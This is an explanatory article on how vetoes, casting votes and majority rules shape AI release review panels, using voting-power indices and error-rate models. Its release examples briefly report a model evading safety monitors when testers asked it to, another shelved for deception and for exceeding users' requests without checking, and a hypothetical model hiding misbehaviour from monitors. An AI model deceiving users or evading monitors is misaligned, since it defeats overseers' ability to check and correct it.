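# Veto and tie-breaking powers in review boards deciding on AI deployment

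## Who proposes, advises on and decides the release of an AI system

The companies that build the most capable AI systems test each new one for dangerous abilities before they let the public use it. Staff write up the results, colleagues or executives review them, and somebody then decides whether to release the system, release it with conditions, delay it or refuse to release it. A group that examines the proposed release during this process is called a review panel. Some panels only advise, while others can block a release. A panel may also give one member a power the rest lack, such as a veto or the deciding vote in a tie. That member's control over the outcome depends partly on the arithmetic of the vote and partly on who else in the company can overrule the panel.

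Written rules for these decisions are recent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. The first company piloted its policy in September 2023, and all twelve had published one by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment. All twelve address accountability, in provisions ranging from a named board of officers to a general description of risk teams.

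### One release from test to launch

In early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out, after internal tests, that its model GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and models at that level need safeguards even during development. OpenAI therefore slowed the launch, expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

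A written report and a review come next. Under OpenAI's policy, the reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal staff panel that makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Elsewhere, the report may be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, found that a few developers have begun to use safety cases, but only for some risks. It also warns that a safety case cannot rule out hazards nobody has thought of, so a panel that relies on one may be more confident in the system's safety than it should be.

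Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would limit Astra's release because of hacking concerns. Two days later OpenAI launched Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the added protections, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run the model with tools, and the option of stricter refusals for users the company flags as high risk.

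Reasonable reviewers could disagree about how safe the evidence in that overview shows Astra to be. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was also harder to monitor, so a reviewer might object that its safety is harder to check. Astra had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to try. The overview does not record a vote or identify who made the decision, which is normal, since AI companies publish almost no votes on releases.

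A company can revise its release decision after launch. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, commits its signatories to update their report on a model when they have reason to think its safety justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. If the risk proves unacceptable, a company can add safeguards, halt the deployment or recall the model. Developers also often use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so they face an earlier decision about internal use. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from such use, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that outsiders know far less about how companies make these internal decisions than about public releases.

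### Four roles and four outcomes

The proposer is the team or executive asking for the release. An adviser examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the decider accepts or rejects the proposal. An overseer, often a company's board of directors, checks whether the others do their work and may have the power to intervene. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly separates "who does what" from "who verifies how it is done", and assigns part of the checking to people inside the company who are independent of those making the risk decisions.

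Companies often merge two of the roles. Under Microsoft's policy, executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test documents and a recommendation. The recommendation sets out the case for deployment, so it combines advising with proposing. The executives or their delegates then decide, and internal audit and the company's board provide oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the published policies, gave Microsoft 0% for designating people who can advise and challenge management on decisions involving risk. The score measures the text of the policy. Microsoft's staff may well object in meetings, but outsiders can't count on that. At the South Korean company Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision, so the body that usually oversees the decision is the one making it.

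The outcomes also overlap. Astra was released to the public with extra monitoring. In September 2026, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google gave limited access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, but withheld it from the public for the time being. Both are conditional releases, but Google's conditions are much more restrictive.

In the clearest recent example of a delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company delayed its next model by six weeks, and chief executive Dario Amodei could extend the delay if he was disappointed with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

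Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had that autumn dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. OpenAI said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked of it without checking with them.

A company can mistakenly approve a system it should have held back, or mistakenly refuse to release one that was safe. The public may find out about a mistaken approval when harm follows, but it will rarely find out about a mistaken refusal, because nobody outside the company gets to use the blocked system.

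### A panel of five

Suppose a product team asks to release a new system, and five reviewers each vote to release or hold it. The senior reviewer chairs the panel and may have a power that the other four lack. If nobody has a special power, release requires three votes.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | The share of the votes that a proposal needs | Three of the five vote to release, and the system goes out. |
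| Quorum | The number of members who must attend for a vote to count | The quorum is three, two members turn up, and they can decide nothing. |
| Veto | The power to stop a release whatever the others want, without the power to force one | Four vote to release, the senior reviewer objects, and the company holds the system back. |
| Casting vote | A vote that settles a tie; its holder may or may not also have an ordinary vote | One member is away, the other four split two against two, and the senior reviewer's second vote decides. |
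| Default | What happens if the panel reaches no decision or refuses the proposal | The panel cannot agree by launch day, and the system stays unreleased. |
| Override | The power of a higher person or body to set aside the panel's decision | All five vote to hold, and the chief executive releases the system anyway. |

Two panels with identical voting rules can produce opposite outcomes, depending on what happens by default when they make no decision. Under the European code, signatories may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, so a deadlock means no release. Other panels can only object to a launch that is already scheduled, so the launch goes ahead if the panel fails to meet.

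Writers on AI governance often use "veto" to mean a power that belongs to a whole committee. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about military uses of AI, proposes committees that could halt the transfer or deployment of research, with triggers fixed in advance and a procedure for appeals. It pairs the veto with collective decision-making. The senior reviewer's veto, by contrast, binds the four other reviewers as well as the proposer.

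### The choices behind a voting rule

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) listed the choices a company faces when it sets up such a board. They expected these boards to decide by voting in virtually every case.

A board deciding whether to release an AI system can require more than half the votes, set a higher threshold such as 67% or unanimity, or choose the option with the most votes even if it falls short of half. The board must also specify what total the fraction applies to, such as all members or only those present. Under a simple majority rule, a release by a panel of five needs three votes if all members count, but only two if three reviewers attend and the rule counts only those present.

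The quorum can be anywhere from one member to all of them, and a natural choice is the number that could form a majority. Schuett and colleagues warn that setting the quorum or the required majority too high could bias a board towards inaction. Inaction is the cautious result if a release needs the board's approval, but not if the release goes ahead unless the board objects.

Some board members may advise without voting, and a board may give an outside expert a vote on a single issue. A board can permit or forbid abstention, though members with a conflict of interest must abstain. On the panel of five, one abstention leaves four voters and makes a tie possible. When a senior reviewer with a veto abstains, the effect depends on the exact wording of the rule. Abstaining blocks the release if it needs the reviewer's consent, but lets it proceed if only an objection can stop it.

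The last question is whether the company has to follow the board's decisions. A contract can bind the company to the decisions of an external board, although the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for breach. If the board is made up of the company's own staff, it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make its decisions legally binding. Where decisions do bind, the rules need to state who may override them. Schuett and colleagues mention one option, which is to let the board of directors do so by the same majority that the ethics board reached.

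The paper's examples are out of date, but its list of choices is less so, because any panel that votes on a release still has to make those choices. Schuett and colleagues wrote the paper in spring 2023, before any company had piloted a frontier safety policy. The bodies they surveyed were mostly large advisory boards: Meta's Oversight Board had 22 members, Microsoft's committee had 20, and a Google council that no longer existed had 8. Only Meta's board could make binding decisions, and those concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram.

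Schuett and colleagues expected the question of voting power, meaning how much each vote counts, to be "irrelevant for most boards" because one person, one vote is so obviously sensible. They named quadratic voting, which lets members express how strongly they feel, as a possible exception. They were probably right about openly unequal votes, since few companies would want to publish a rule that gives the chair three votes. But a veto has the same effect without openly giving anyone extra votes.

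The panel of five makes this exact. Give the senior reviewer a veto and keep the majority of three, so that a release needs the senior reviewer and at least two others. Now drop the veto and give the senior reviewer three votes instead, leave the others with one each, and require five of the seven votes for a release. The senior reviewer and two colleagues make five, which is enough. The four colleagues on their own make four, which is not. In every possible vote the two rules give the same result. (A unanimity rule also creates vetoes, but it gives one to each of the five, and voting power stays equal.)

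A casting vote gives the senior reviewer less additional power than a veto. It has no effect when all five members vote, because a tie cannot occur. When one of the ordinary members is absent, the senior reviewer decides a two-two split, which is equivalent to having two votes out of five when a release needs three.

A person's share of the votes is a poor measure of their control over releases. The senior reviewer holds three of the seven votes, about 43%, but can veto every release and needs two colleagues to approve one. A first measure of how much control a person has through a veto or tie-breaking vote is how often that person is decisive, meaning that changing their vote, with the others fixed, would change the outcome. This measure covers only formal authority, the right to decide under the written rules. Actual influence can be smaller if the chief executive is free to override a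 veto, or larger if a product team that expects a veto never asks for the release.

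## How much control a veto or casting vote gives

The theory of voting power counts how often a reviewer's vote is decisive by considering only the panel's voting rule. Each member votes yes or no on the release, with no abstentions, and the rule gives an outcome for every possible pattern of votes. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) requires only that a unanimous yes passes the proposal, a unanimous no defeats it, and additional yes votes never turn a pass into a defeat. A panel of five has 32 possible patterns of votes. For any one reviewer, the other four can vote in 16 ways.

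### Three measures of voting power

A member's Banzhaf measure is the share of the other members' possible voting patterns in which that member's vote decides the outcome. If a panel of five reviewers with equal votes needs three votes to approve a release, a reviewer's vote is decisive only when the other four split two to two. That happens in 6 of the 16 possible patterns, so each reviewer's measure is 0.375.

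John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, proposed the measure in a 1965 article on weighted voting and later applied it to presidential elections in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces it to a 1946 paper by the statistician Lionel Penrose. Penrose began with how often the result matches a member's vote. For one of five members with equal votes, it matches in 22 of the 32 possible voting patterns. Some of these matches are luck, because even a member with no influence agrees with the outcome half the time.

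Luxembourg was in that position in the European Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972. It had one vote out of 17, and a proposal needed 12. The other countries each had two or four votes, so their combined votes for a proposal were always even and could never equal 11. Penrose corrected for luck by doubling the success rate and subtracting one. Luxembourg then scores zero, and a reviewer on the panel of five scores 2 × 22/32 − 1, which is again 0.375.

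Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). A member's score is the share of orderings in which that member turns a losing group into a winning one. Suppose the five reviewers line up from the keenest on release to the most reluctant and join the yes side one at a time. The third person in line completes the majority. Five people can stand in 120 orders, and each of them is third in 24, so each scores 0.2. Shapley-Shubik scores always add up to 1, but Banzhaf scores generally don't.

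The sociologist James Coleman split a member's power into two parts. The power to prevent action is the share of approvals the member could have stopped by switching to no. The power to initiate action is the share of refusals the member could have turned into approvals by switching to yes. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) also measured the whole body's power to act, which is the share of all voting patterns that end in approval. On the panel of five equals, 16 of the 32 patterns end in approval, so the panel's power to act is 0.5. Each member's powers to prevent and to initiate are both 0.375.

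The Shapley-Shubik index comes from game theory, where it estimates the share of a prize each player can expect when the winners divide it. Coleman objected that most committees have no prize to divide. They decide whether to take an action that will affect everyone. Releasing an AI system is a decision of this kind, so the Banzhaf and Coleman measures suit it better.

### One veto, then two

Now suppose the senior reviewer must be among the three yes votes. The table groups the 16 possible combinations of the four colleagues' votes by how many of them want to release.

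| Colleagues voting yes | Patterns | Outcome under a simple majority | Outcome if the senior reviewer has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Hold | Hold |
| 1 | 4 | Hold | Hold |
| 2 | 6 | Senior reviewer decides | Senior reviewer decides |
| 3 | 4 | Release | Senior reviewer decides |
| 4 | 1 | Release | Senior reviewer decides |

The veto makes the senior reviewer decisive in 11 of the 16 patterns instead of 6. In the five extra patterns, the colleagues have a majority for release without the senior reviewer. Each colleague loses influence and is decisive in only 3 of the 16 patterns, those in which the senior reviewer and exactly one of the other three colleagues vote yes. When the members are lined up from keenest to most reluctant, the senior reviewer completes the winning group from third, fourth or fifth place. This gives the senior reviewer a Shapley-Shubik score of 0.6, and each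 colleague has 0.1.

If every voting pattern is equally likely, the panel approves 11 proposals out of 32, down from 16 without the veto. The senior reviewer could have stopped any of the 11, so their power to prevent is 1. Their power to initiate is 11/21, or about 0.52, because their yes would have reversed 11 of the 21 refusals. In the other ten, too few colleagues support the release for the senior reviewer's vote to change the result.

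The senior reviewer's power to initiate action rises from 0.375 to 0.52, even though a veto cannot force a release. This is because the senior reviewer now causes more of the refusals. A veto holder can always withdraw an objection, which counts as initiating action under Coleman's measure.

*Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller, 2019) describes the same structure in national constitutions under which only the legislature can pass bills and the executive can veto them by withholding approval. In the United States, Congress can override the president's veto with a large enough majority. Coleman estimated that this override probably accounts for only 6.6% of the country's total power to enact legislation.

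An override on the panel of five has a similarly small effect on the number of releases. If the four colleagues can override the senior reviewer when they all agree, approvals rise from 11 patterns to 12. The senior reviewer remains decisive in 10 patterns of 16. The Shapley-Shubik score falls much further, from 0.6 to 0.4, because the senior reviewer no longer settles the outcome in orderings where they are the most reluctant of the five. Those orderings matter both to a company worried about one very cautious person blocking everything and to anyone who wants that person to be able to do so.

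Suppose a second reviewer, perhaps the head of security, also gets a veto. A release then needs both veto holders and at least one of the other three members. Each veto holder is decisive in 7 of the 16 patterns of the other members' votes, and each ordinary member in only 1. The Shapley-Shubik scores are 0.45 for a veto holder and 0.033 for an ordinary member. Only 7 of the 32 possible voting patterns for the full board end in approval.

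The senior reviewer's power to prevent is still 1, but the power to initiate has dropped to 7/25, or 0.28. By the Banzhaf measure, each of two veto holders on a panel has only slightly more power (7/16) than a member of a panel with no vetoes (6/16). Each further veto reduces the number of voting patterns that lead to approval, from 7 to 4, then 2, then 1, when approval requires a unanimous vote. Coleman found that the United Nations Security Council, where five permanent members hold vetoes, originally had almost no power to act, and that enlarging it reduced that power further.

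Percentages of the total power can hide such losses. Felsenthal and Machover give an example that can be applied to a review panel. Four members have equal votes and a release needs three, so each member has a quarter of the power and is decisive in 3 of every 8 voting patterns. The company then makes one member a non-voting adviser but still requires three votes. Each remaining member's share of the power rises to a third, but each is now decisive in only 2 of every 8 patterns, because a release needs all three of them.

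### Casting votes

Some chairs vote only when the other members tie. On a panel with four ordinary members and a chair of this kind, the chair is decisive when the four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible voting patterns. An ordinary member of a panel of five is decisive in the same proportion of cases. The tie-breaking rule is equivalent to giving the chair an ordinary vote, because without a tie among the other four, a fifth vote could not change the result.

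The chair and the ordinary members no longer have equal power when absences leave three ordinary members present. No tie can then occur, so the chair has no power, while each member is decisive in 2 of the 4 ways the other two can vote. Niemi, Bjurulf and Blewis (1983), in *The power of the chairman*, found that an ordinary member is more likely to get their way than a chair with only a tie-breaking vote, and absences are enough to produce that ranking here.

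Niemi and colleagues found that a chair with both an ordinary vote and a casting vote had more control over the outcome than any other member. On a panel of four, such a chair in effect has two votes out of five and loses only when all three colleagues disagree with them. The chair is therefore decisive in 6 of the 8 possible combinations of the other members' votes, while each colleague is decisive in 2 of 8.

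Without the casting vote, a two-two split on this panel would mean no release, and only 5 of the 16 voting patterns would end in approval. With it, 8 do, so the casting vote makes release easier here, whereas a veto makes it harder. If a tie would instead let a scheduled launch proceed, the casting vote would make release harder, reducing the number of patterns that end in release from 11 to 8.

| Rule | Senior reviewer decisive | Each ordinary colleague decisive | Senior reviewer's Shapley-Shubik score | Senior reviewer's power to prevent | Senior reviewer's power to initiate | Patterns ending in release |
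|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, no special power | 6/16 | 6/16 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 16/32 |
| Five members, one veto | 11/16 | 3/16 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 11/32 |
| Five members, one veto that four colleagues can override | 10/16 | 4/16 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 12/32 |
| Five members, two vetoes | 7/16 | 1/16 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 7/32 |
| Four members, no special power | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 5/16 |
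| Four members, senior reviewer has a casting vote | 6/8 | 2/8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 8/16 |

By the Banzhaf measure, the casting vote on a panel of four (0.75) gives more power than the veto on a panel of five (about 0.69). But a panel of five can tie only when someone is missing. Suppose the panel either meets in full or lacks exactly one ordinary member, and a release always needs three votes. With one member missing, a veto holder is decisive in 4 of the 8 ways the other members can vote, and a casting-vote holder in 6. Averaged over all meetings, the casting vote gives more power only if someone is missing from more than five meetings in nine, so the veto is the stronger power on a panel with decent attendance.

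### How often a panel ties

A casting vote matters only in a tie, and ties become rarer as panels grow. If each member votes by coin toss, a panel of four ties 37.5% of the time and a panel of twenty 17.6%. For larger panels, the chance of a tie is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the panel's size, so a panel four times as large ties about half as often.

Reviewers read the same test results, and most systems that reach a panel probably look either acceptable or unacceptable to most of its members. A model that treats votes as coin tosses leaves out this agreement, which can be added in two ways. The first gives each reviewer the same fixed chance of voting yes, such as 70% or 90%. The second lets that chance vary from system to system, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely, but keeps it the same for all reviewers of a given system. Under the second approach,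 every possible number of yes votes is equally likely, so a panel with an even number of voters, *m*, ties on average once in *m* + 1 votes.

| Voters | Coin tosses | Each 70% likely to vote yes | Each 90% likely to vote yes | Shared leaning that varies by system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 26.5% | 4.9% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 31.3% | 18.5% | 1.5% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 10.3% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 17.6% | 3.1% | under 0.01% | 4.8% |

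A veto matters most on a panel that is inclined to approve, whereas a casting vote matters most on a small panel whose members are evenly divided. If each of the veto holder's four colleagues is 90% likely to favour release, at least two of them do so 99.6% of the time, and the veto holder is decisive in all those cases. If each colleague is only 10% likely to favour release, the veto holder is decisive about 5% of the time, because the others usually hold the system back anyway.

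### What the measures leave out

Standard power indices treat every pattern of votes as equally likely. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) rejected these indices because they either ignore what voters want or include it in ways that give unstable results. They also argued that the indices miss the strategic side of procedure, especially the power to set the agenda. In a follow-up, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), they criticised modelling uncertainty by spreading outcomes evenly over all possible "states of the world".

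The complaint about preferences is strong for a small panel whose members know each other. Suppose that the five reviewers differ only in how much risk they will accept. Under a simple majority, the panel releases the system whenever the third most tolerant reviewer is satisfied. If the senior reviewer is among the three most tolerant, a veto changes nothing, because the senior reviewer is willing to release whenever a majority is. If the senior reviewer is the fourth or fifth most tolerant, the veto lets them decide every case alone. A score of 11/16 describes neither situation, and a company that has watched its reviewers for a year knows which one it is in.

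Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, used election results to test the assumption that voters behave like independent coin tosses. If they did, the winning margin, as a share of the vote, would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so large states would have much closer elections than small ones. Gelman and colleagues took the margins in every US state for the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and fitted a curve in which the margin varies with a power of turnout. The coin-toss model predicts an exponent of −0.5, but the best fit was −0.16. The curves for state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections were also much flatter than the model predicts.

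To find out why, they removed the national swing from each presidential election, shuffled the congressional districts at random and combined them into artificial states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the coin-toss value. So the assumption fails because real voters' choices are correlated, as they respond to the same scandals, recessions and regional loyalties.

These elections had thousands or millions of voters, so we can infer little from their exponents about a panel of five. The explanation applies better to panels, since reviewers who read the same safety report have at least as much in common as voters who live through the same recession. With the shared leaning from the table of ties, an ordinary member of a five-person majority panel is decisive 20% of the time, compared with 37.5% in the coin-toss model. A veto holder is decisive 60% of the time, compared with 69%.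 Adding the veto cuts approvals from 50% to 40%, compared with a cut to 34% in the coin-toss model.

The figures of 20% and 60% are the Shapley-Shubik scores. Felsenthal and Machover report that the mathematician Philip Straffin derived that index from an assumption of this kind in 1977, which explains the match. They object that the assumption makes the voters act like identical clones, so the result no longer measures the rule alone. But when reviewers work from the same evidence, treating them as identical is probably more accurate than treating their votes as separate coin tosses.

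Defenders of the indices mostly accept that real voters are not random. Replying to Garrett and Tsebelis, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) argued in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* that a power index describes the decision rule as an "empty shell", without the people who fill it. Preferences and alliances change, and a constitution should not depend on them. The score is also a benchmark. An analyst who later learns how members actually vote can see how much of a member's influence comes from the rule and how much from everything else. Coleman took a similar view from the start, writing that the analysis gives no basis for predicting behaviour but is a useful input to predictions.

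Gelman and colleagues accept judging a rule in advance, but they want the assumptions to be right on average. They point out that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. This seems correct, and it limits how a company can use the numbers above. The prediction that a veto will cut approvals from 50% to 34% deserves little trust. Other results hold for any pattern of opinion. A veto holder can stop every release, a casting vote has no effect on a full panel of five, and a second veto can never make an approval more likely if the members vote as they did before.

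The benchmark is also useful for detecting power that is not written into the rules. If one member of the panel of five equals, perhaps the senior reviewer's deputy, always votes as the senior reviewer does, the pair acts as one voter with two of the five votes. This is equivalent to the senior reviewer having a casting vote on a panel of four, so the senior reviewer is decisive in 6 of 8 patterns without any formal privilege.

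Granic and Wagner (2018), in *Where Power Resides in Committees*, observed this kind of deference in experiments with three-person committees choosing among three options, where the chair's vote broke ties. Chairs got their preferred outcome more often than the theory of rational voting predicts, mainly because one of the other two members sided with them. The effect was stronger when the chair had a legitimate claim to the role than when the role was assigned at random. A senior reviewer at an AI company usually has such a claim, and may also have a veto. With a veto and one loyal deputy on the panel of five, the senior reviewer is decisive in 7 of the 8 ways the other three members can vote.

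## How a veto changes mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals

Voting-power scores measure how often a veto can change a release decision, but not whether the changes are improvements. Judging that requires a model in which a system is either safe enough to release or not, and each reviewer has some chance of telling which. The best-known such model is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters judge independently and that each is right with the same probability. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if that probability is above one half, and falls if it is below.

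When each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three reviewers, 94.2% with five and 96.7% with seven. These figures apply only to disputes about facts. If two reviewers agree on how dangerous a system is but disagree on how much danger is acceptable, neither is mistaken in Condorcet's sense.

### One approval or several

The jury theorem counts all errors together, but a veto reduces mistaken approvals and increases mistaken refusals. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects both kinds of error. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. If two reviewers are each independently right 80% of the time, a hierarchy would let through 4% of unsafe systems and block 36% of safe ones, while a polyarchy would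 let through 36% of unsafe systems and block 4% of safe ones.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, gave the general formula for a committee. If each of *n* members votes yes with probability *p*, and a project needs at least *k* yes votes, the chance of approval is

h(k, n, p) = the sum, from j = k to j = n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. On the panel of five, *p* is 0.8 for a safe system and 0.2 for an unsafe one. Under a simple majority, the chance of a mistaken approval is h(3, 5, 0.2), or 5.8%. The chance of a mistaken refusal is the same, because the reviewers are equally good at recognising safe and unsafe systems.

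With a veto, release requires the senior reviewer's yes and at least two of the other four votes, so the probability of release becomes *p* × h(2, 4, *p*). For an unsafe system this is 0.2 × 0.181, or 3.6%. For a safe one it is 0.8 × 0.973, or 77.8%, so the panel blocks 22.2% of safe systems.

| Votes needed for release | Unsafe systems approved by mistake | Safe systems refused by mistake |
|---|---|---|
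| Any three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Three of five, including the senior reviewer | 3.6% | 22.2% |
| Any four of five | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67.2% |

For 2.2% of unsafe systems and 16.4% of safe ones, the senior reviewer blocks a release that most of the panel supports. When one reviewer disagrees with three or four others who are just as accurate, the lone reviewer is usually wrong.

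### When the veto is worth its cost

Let *q* be the share of proposed systems that are unsafe, *A* the cost of a mistaken approval and *R* the cost of a mistaken refusal. The veto is better than simple majority if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it blocks:

q × A × 0.0218 > (1 − q) × R × 0.1638

The veto is better when *A*/*R* is greater than about 7.5 × (1 − q)/q. If half the proposed systems are unsafe, a mistaken approval has to be more than about 7.5 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. If 10% are unsafe, it has to be about 68 times as bad, and if 1% are, about 745 times. Sah and Stiglitz combine these quantities into a single number, β, which here equals qA/((1 − q)R), so the veto is better when β is above about 7.5.

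For comparison, the English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Çelebi and Penczynski's *Strategic Reasoning in Jury Decisions* converts his ratio of 10 into a requirement that jurors be 91% sure before convicting. By the same conversion, a ratio of 68 would require a reviewer to be 98.6% sure that a system is safe before voting to release it.

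That is strict, though some releases may justify it. A refusal that only delays a model by six weeks does much less harm than one that ends the project, and a lower *R* raises the ratio. A mistaken approval does more harm if the company cannot recall the system.

A company that fears mistaken approvals enough to prefer the veto to a simple majority should instead require any four of the five votes. If 10% of systems are unsafe, the four-vote rule beats the veto when *A*/*R* is above about 13, and beats simple majority when *A*/*R* is above 4 × (1 − q)/q, which is 36. Unanimity becomes the best of the four rules in the table only when the ratio is above 576.

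On a five-member board where the senior reviewer has a veto, three yes votes are enough to approve a release if one is the senior reviewer's, but four are not enough if the senior reviewer votes no. If the five reviewers are equally accurate, four yes votes are stronger evidence of safety than three, whoever casts them, so the veto can block a release with stronger evidence of safety than one the board approves.

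Sah and Stiglitz proved that a committee should require more votes when the mix of proposals is worse. They also proved that if members are equally prone to both kinds of error, the best rule moves closer to simple majority as members become more accurate. On the panel of five, again with 10% of systems unsafe, requiring four votes beats requiring three only if a mistaken approval is more than 36 times as harmful as a mistaken refusal when members are 80% accurate, and more than 81 times as harmful when they are 90% accurate.

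They also considered the work and delay that reviewing involves. A hierarchy saves work because each level examines only what the level below has approved, but it delays every project that gets through. In this example, a senior reviewer who waited for two colleagues' approval would still have to examine 89% of the proposals, so the company would save little work but would delay almost every release.

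### A more accurate senior reviewer

Companies usually give a veto to someone whose judgment they trust more than the average reviewer's. If the senior reviewer's accuracy is *s* and the other four reviewers' accuracy stays at 80%, the veto beats simple majority when *A*/*R* is above 30.1 × (1 − s)/s × (1 − q)/q. The table shows the results when 10% of proposed systems are unsafe.

| Senior reviewer's accuracy | Cost ratio above which the veto beats simple majority | Cost ratios at which the veto is the best of the four rules |
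|---|---|---|
| 70% | 116 | None |
| 80% | 68 | None |
| 90% | 30 | 30 to 63 |
| 95% | 14 | 14 to 183 |

Unless the senior reviewer is right at least about 87% of the time, the veto is not the best of the four rules at any cost ratio. A company would struggle to check whether its senior reviewer meets that standard, because mistaken refusals rarely come to light. A reviewer who blocks too much can therefore keep a reputation for good judgment.

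### Reviewers who read the same test report

So far we have assumed that the five reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same misleading test results, they are likely to make the same mistake. For example, if a model can hide its misbehaviour from the company's monitors, every reviewer would see a reassuring report.

Suppose the report points to the right answer for 90% of systems, and each reviewer has an 87.5% chance of voting in line with it. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall. Each pair of figures in the table gives the rate of mistaken approvals, then the rate of mistaken refusals.

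| Votes needed for release | All five read the same report | Four read the report; the senior reviewer has separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | 11.3% / 11.3% | 11.3% / 11.3% |
| Three of five, including the senior reviewer | 9.6% / 21.7% | 3.4% / 27.9% |
| Any four of five | 8.9% / 20.9% | 6.7% / 23.1% |
| All five | 5.1% / 53.8% | 1.2% / 57.8% |

When reviewers share a report, the majority's error rate nearly doubles, from 5.8% to 11.3%. Adding reviewers barely helps, because a very large panel would follow the report and be wrong 10% of the time. Sharing a report weakens the protection from unanimity most, raising mistaken approvals from 0.03% to 5.1%, because five people who agree about one misleading report have little more evidence than one person would.

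A veto helps little if the senior reviewer has read the same report as everyone else. It lowers mistaken approvals only from 11.3% to 9.6%, and the four-vote rule leads to fewer mistaken approvals and fewer mistaken refusals than the veto does.

In the last column, the senior reviewer is still right only 80% of the time but judges from separate evidence, such as tests by another team. The veto cuts mistaken approvals from 11.3% to 3.4%. With 10% of systems unsafe, it beats simple majority at any cost ratio above 19, compared with 55 when everyone shares the report. It is also the best of the four rules for ratios up to about 121. In this example, separate evidence increases the value of a veto more than raising the senior reviewer's accuracy to 90% did in the independent case.

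### Voting against one's own evidence

All these figures depend on reviewers voting as their own evidence suggests. Sah and Stiglitz argued that members who share the same goal would vote this way even if they took each other's votes into account. But the only alternative they considered was voting against the evidence. A reviewer could also vote yes regardless of the evidence, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that under unanimity this possibility can undo the protection the rule seems to offer against mistaken approvals.

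Their model concerns juries that must be unanimous to convict. Applying it to AI depends on which outcome needs every reviewer's agreement. If every reviewer must approve a release, then releasing corresponds to convicting, even though a conviction sounds like a verdict against the system. A mistaken approval then corresponds to convicting an innocent person. If a scheduled launch instead goes ahead unless every reviewer objects, refusing corresponds to convicting, and wrongful convictions correspond to mistaken refusals.

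When a conviction requires every juror to vote guilty, one juror's vote matters only if all the others vote guilty. Çelebi and Penczynski work through a case in which half the defendants are guilty and each juror's evidence is right two-thirds of the time. If a juror sees evidence of innocence, the chance of guilt based on that evidence alone is 33%. If two other jurors vote guilty based on their own evidence, the chance rises to 67%, and if six do, it rises to 97%. So a juror who wants the right verdict has a reason to vote guilty despite seeing evidence of innocence.

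If everyone reasoned this way, a guilty vote would contain no information, and jurors would no longer have a reason to ignore their own evidence. In equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy alone, jurors who see evidence of innocence sometimes vote guilty. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity can then produce high rates of both errors, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

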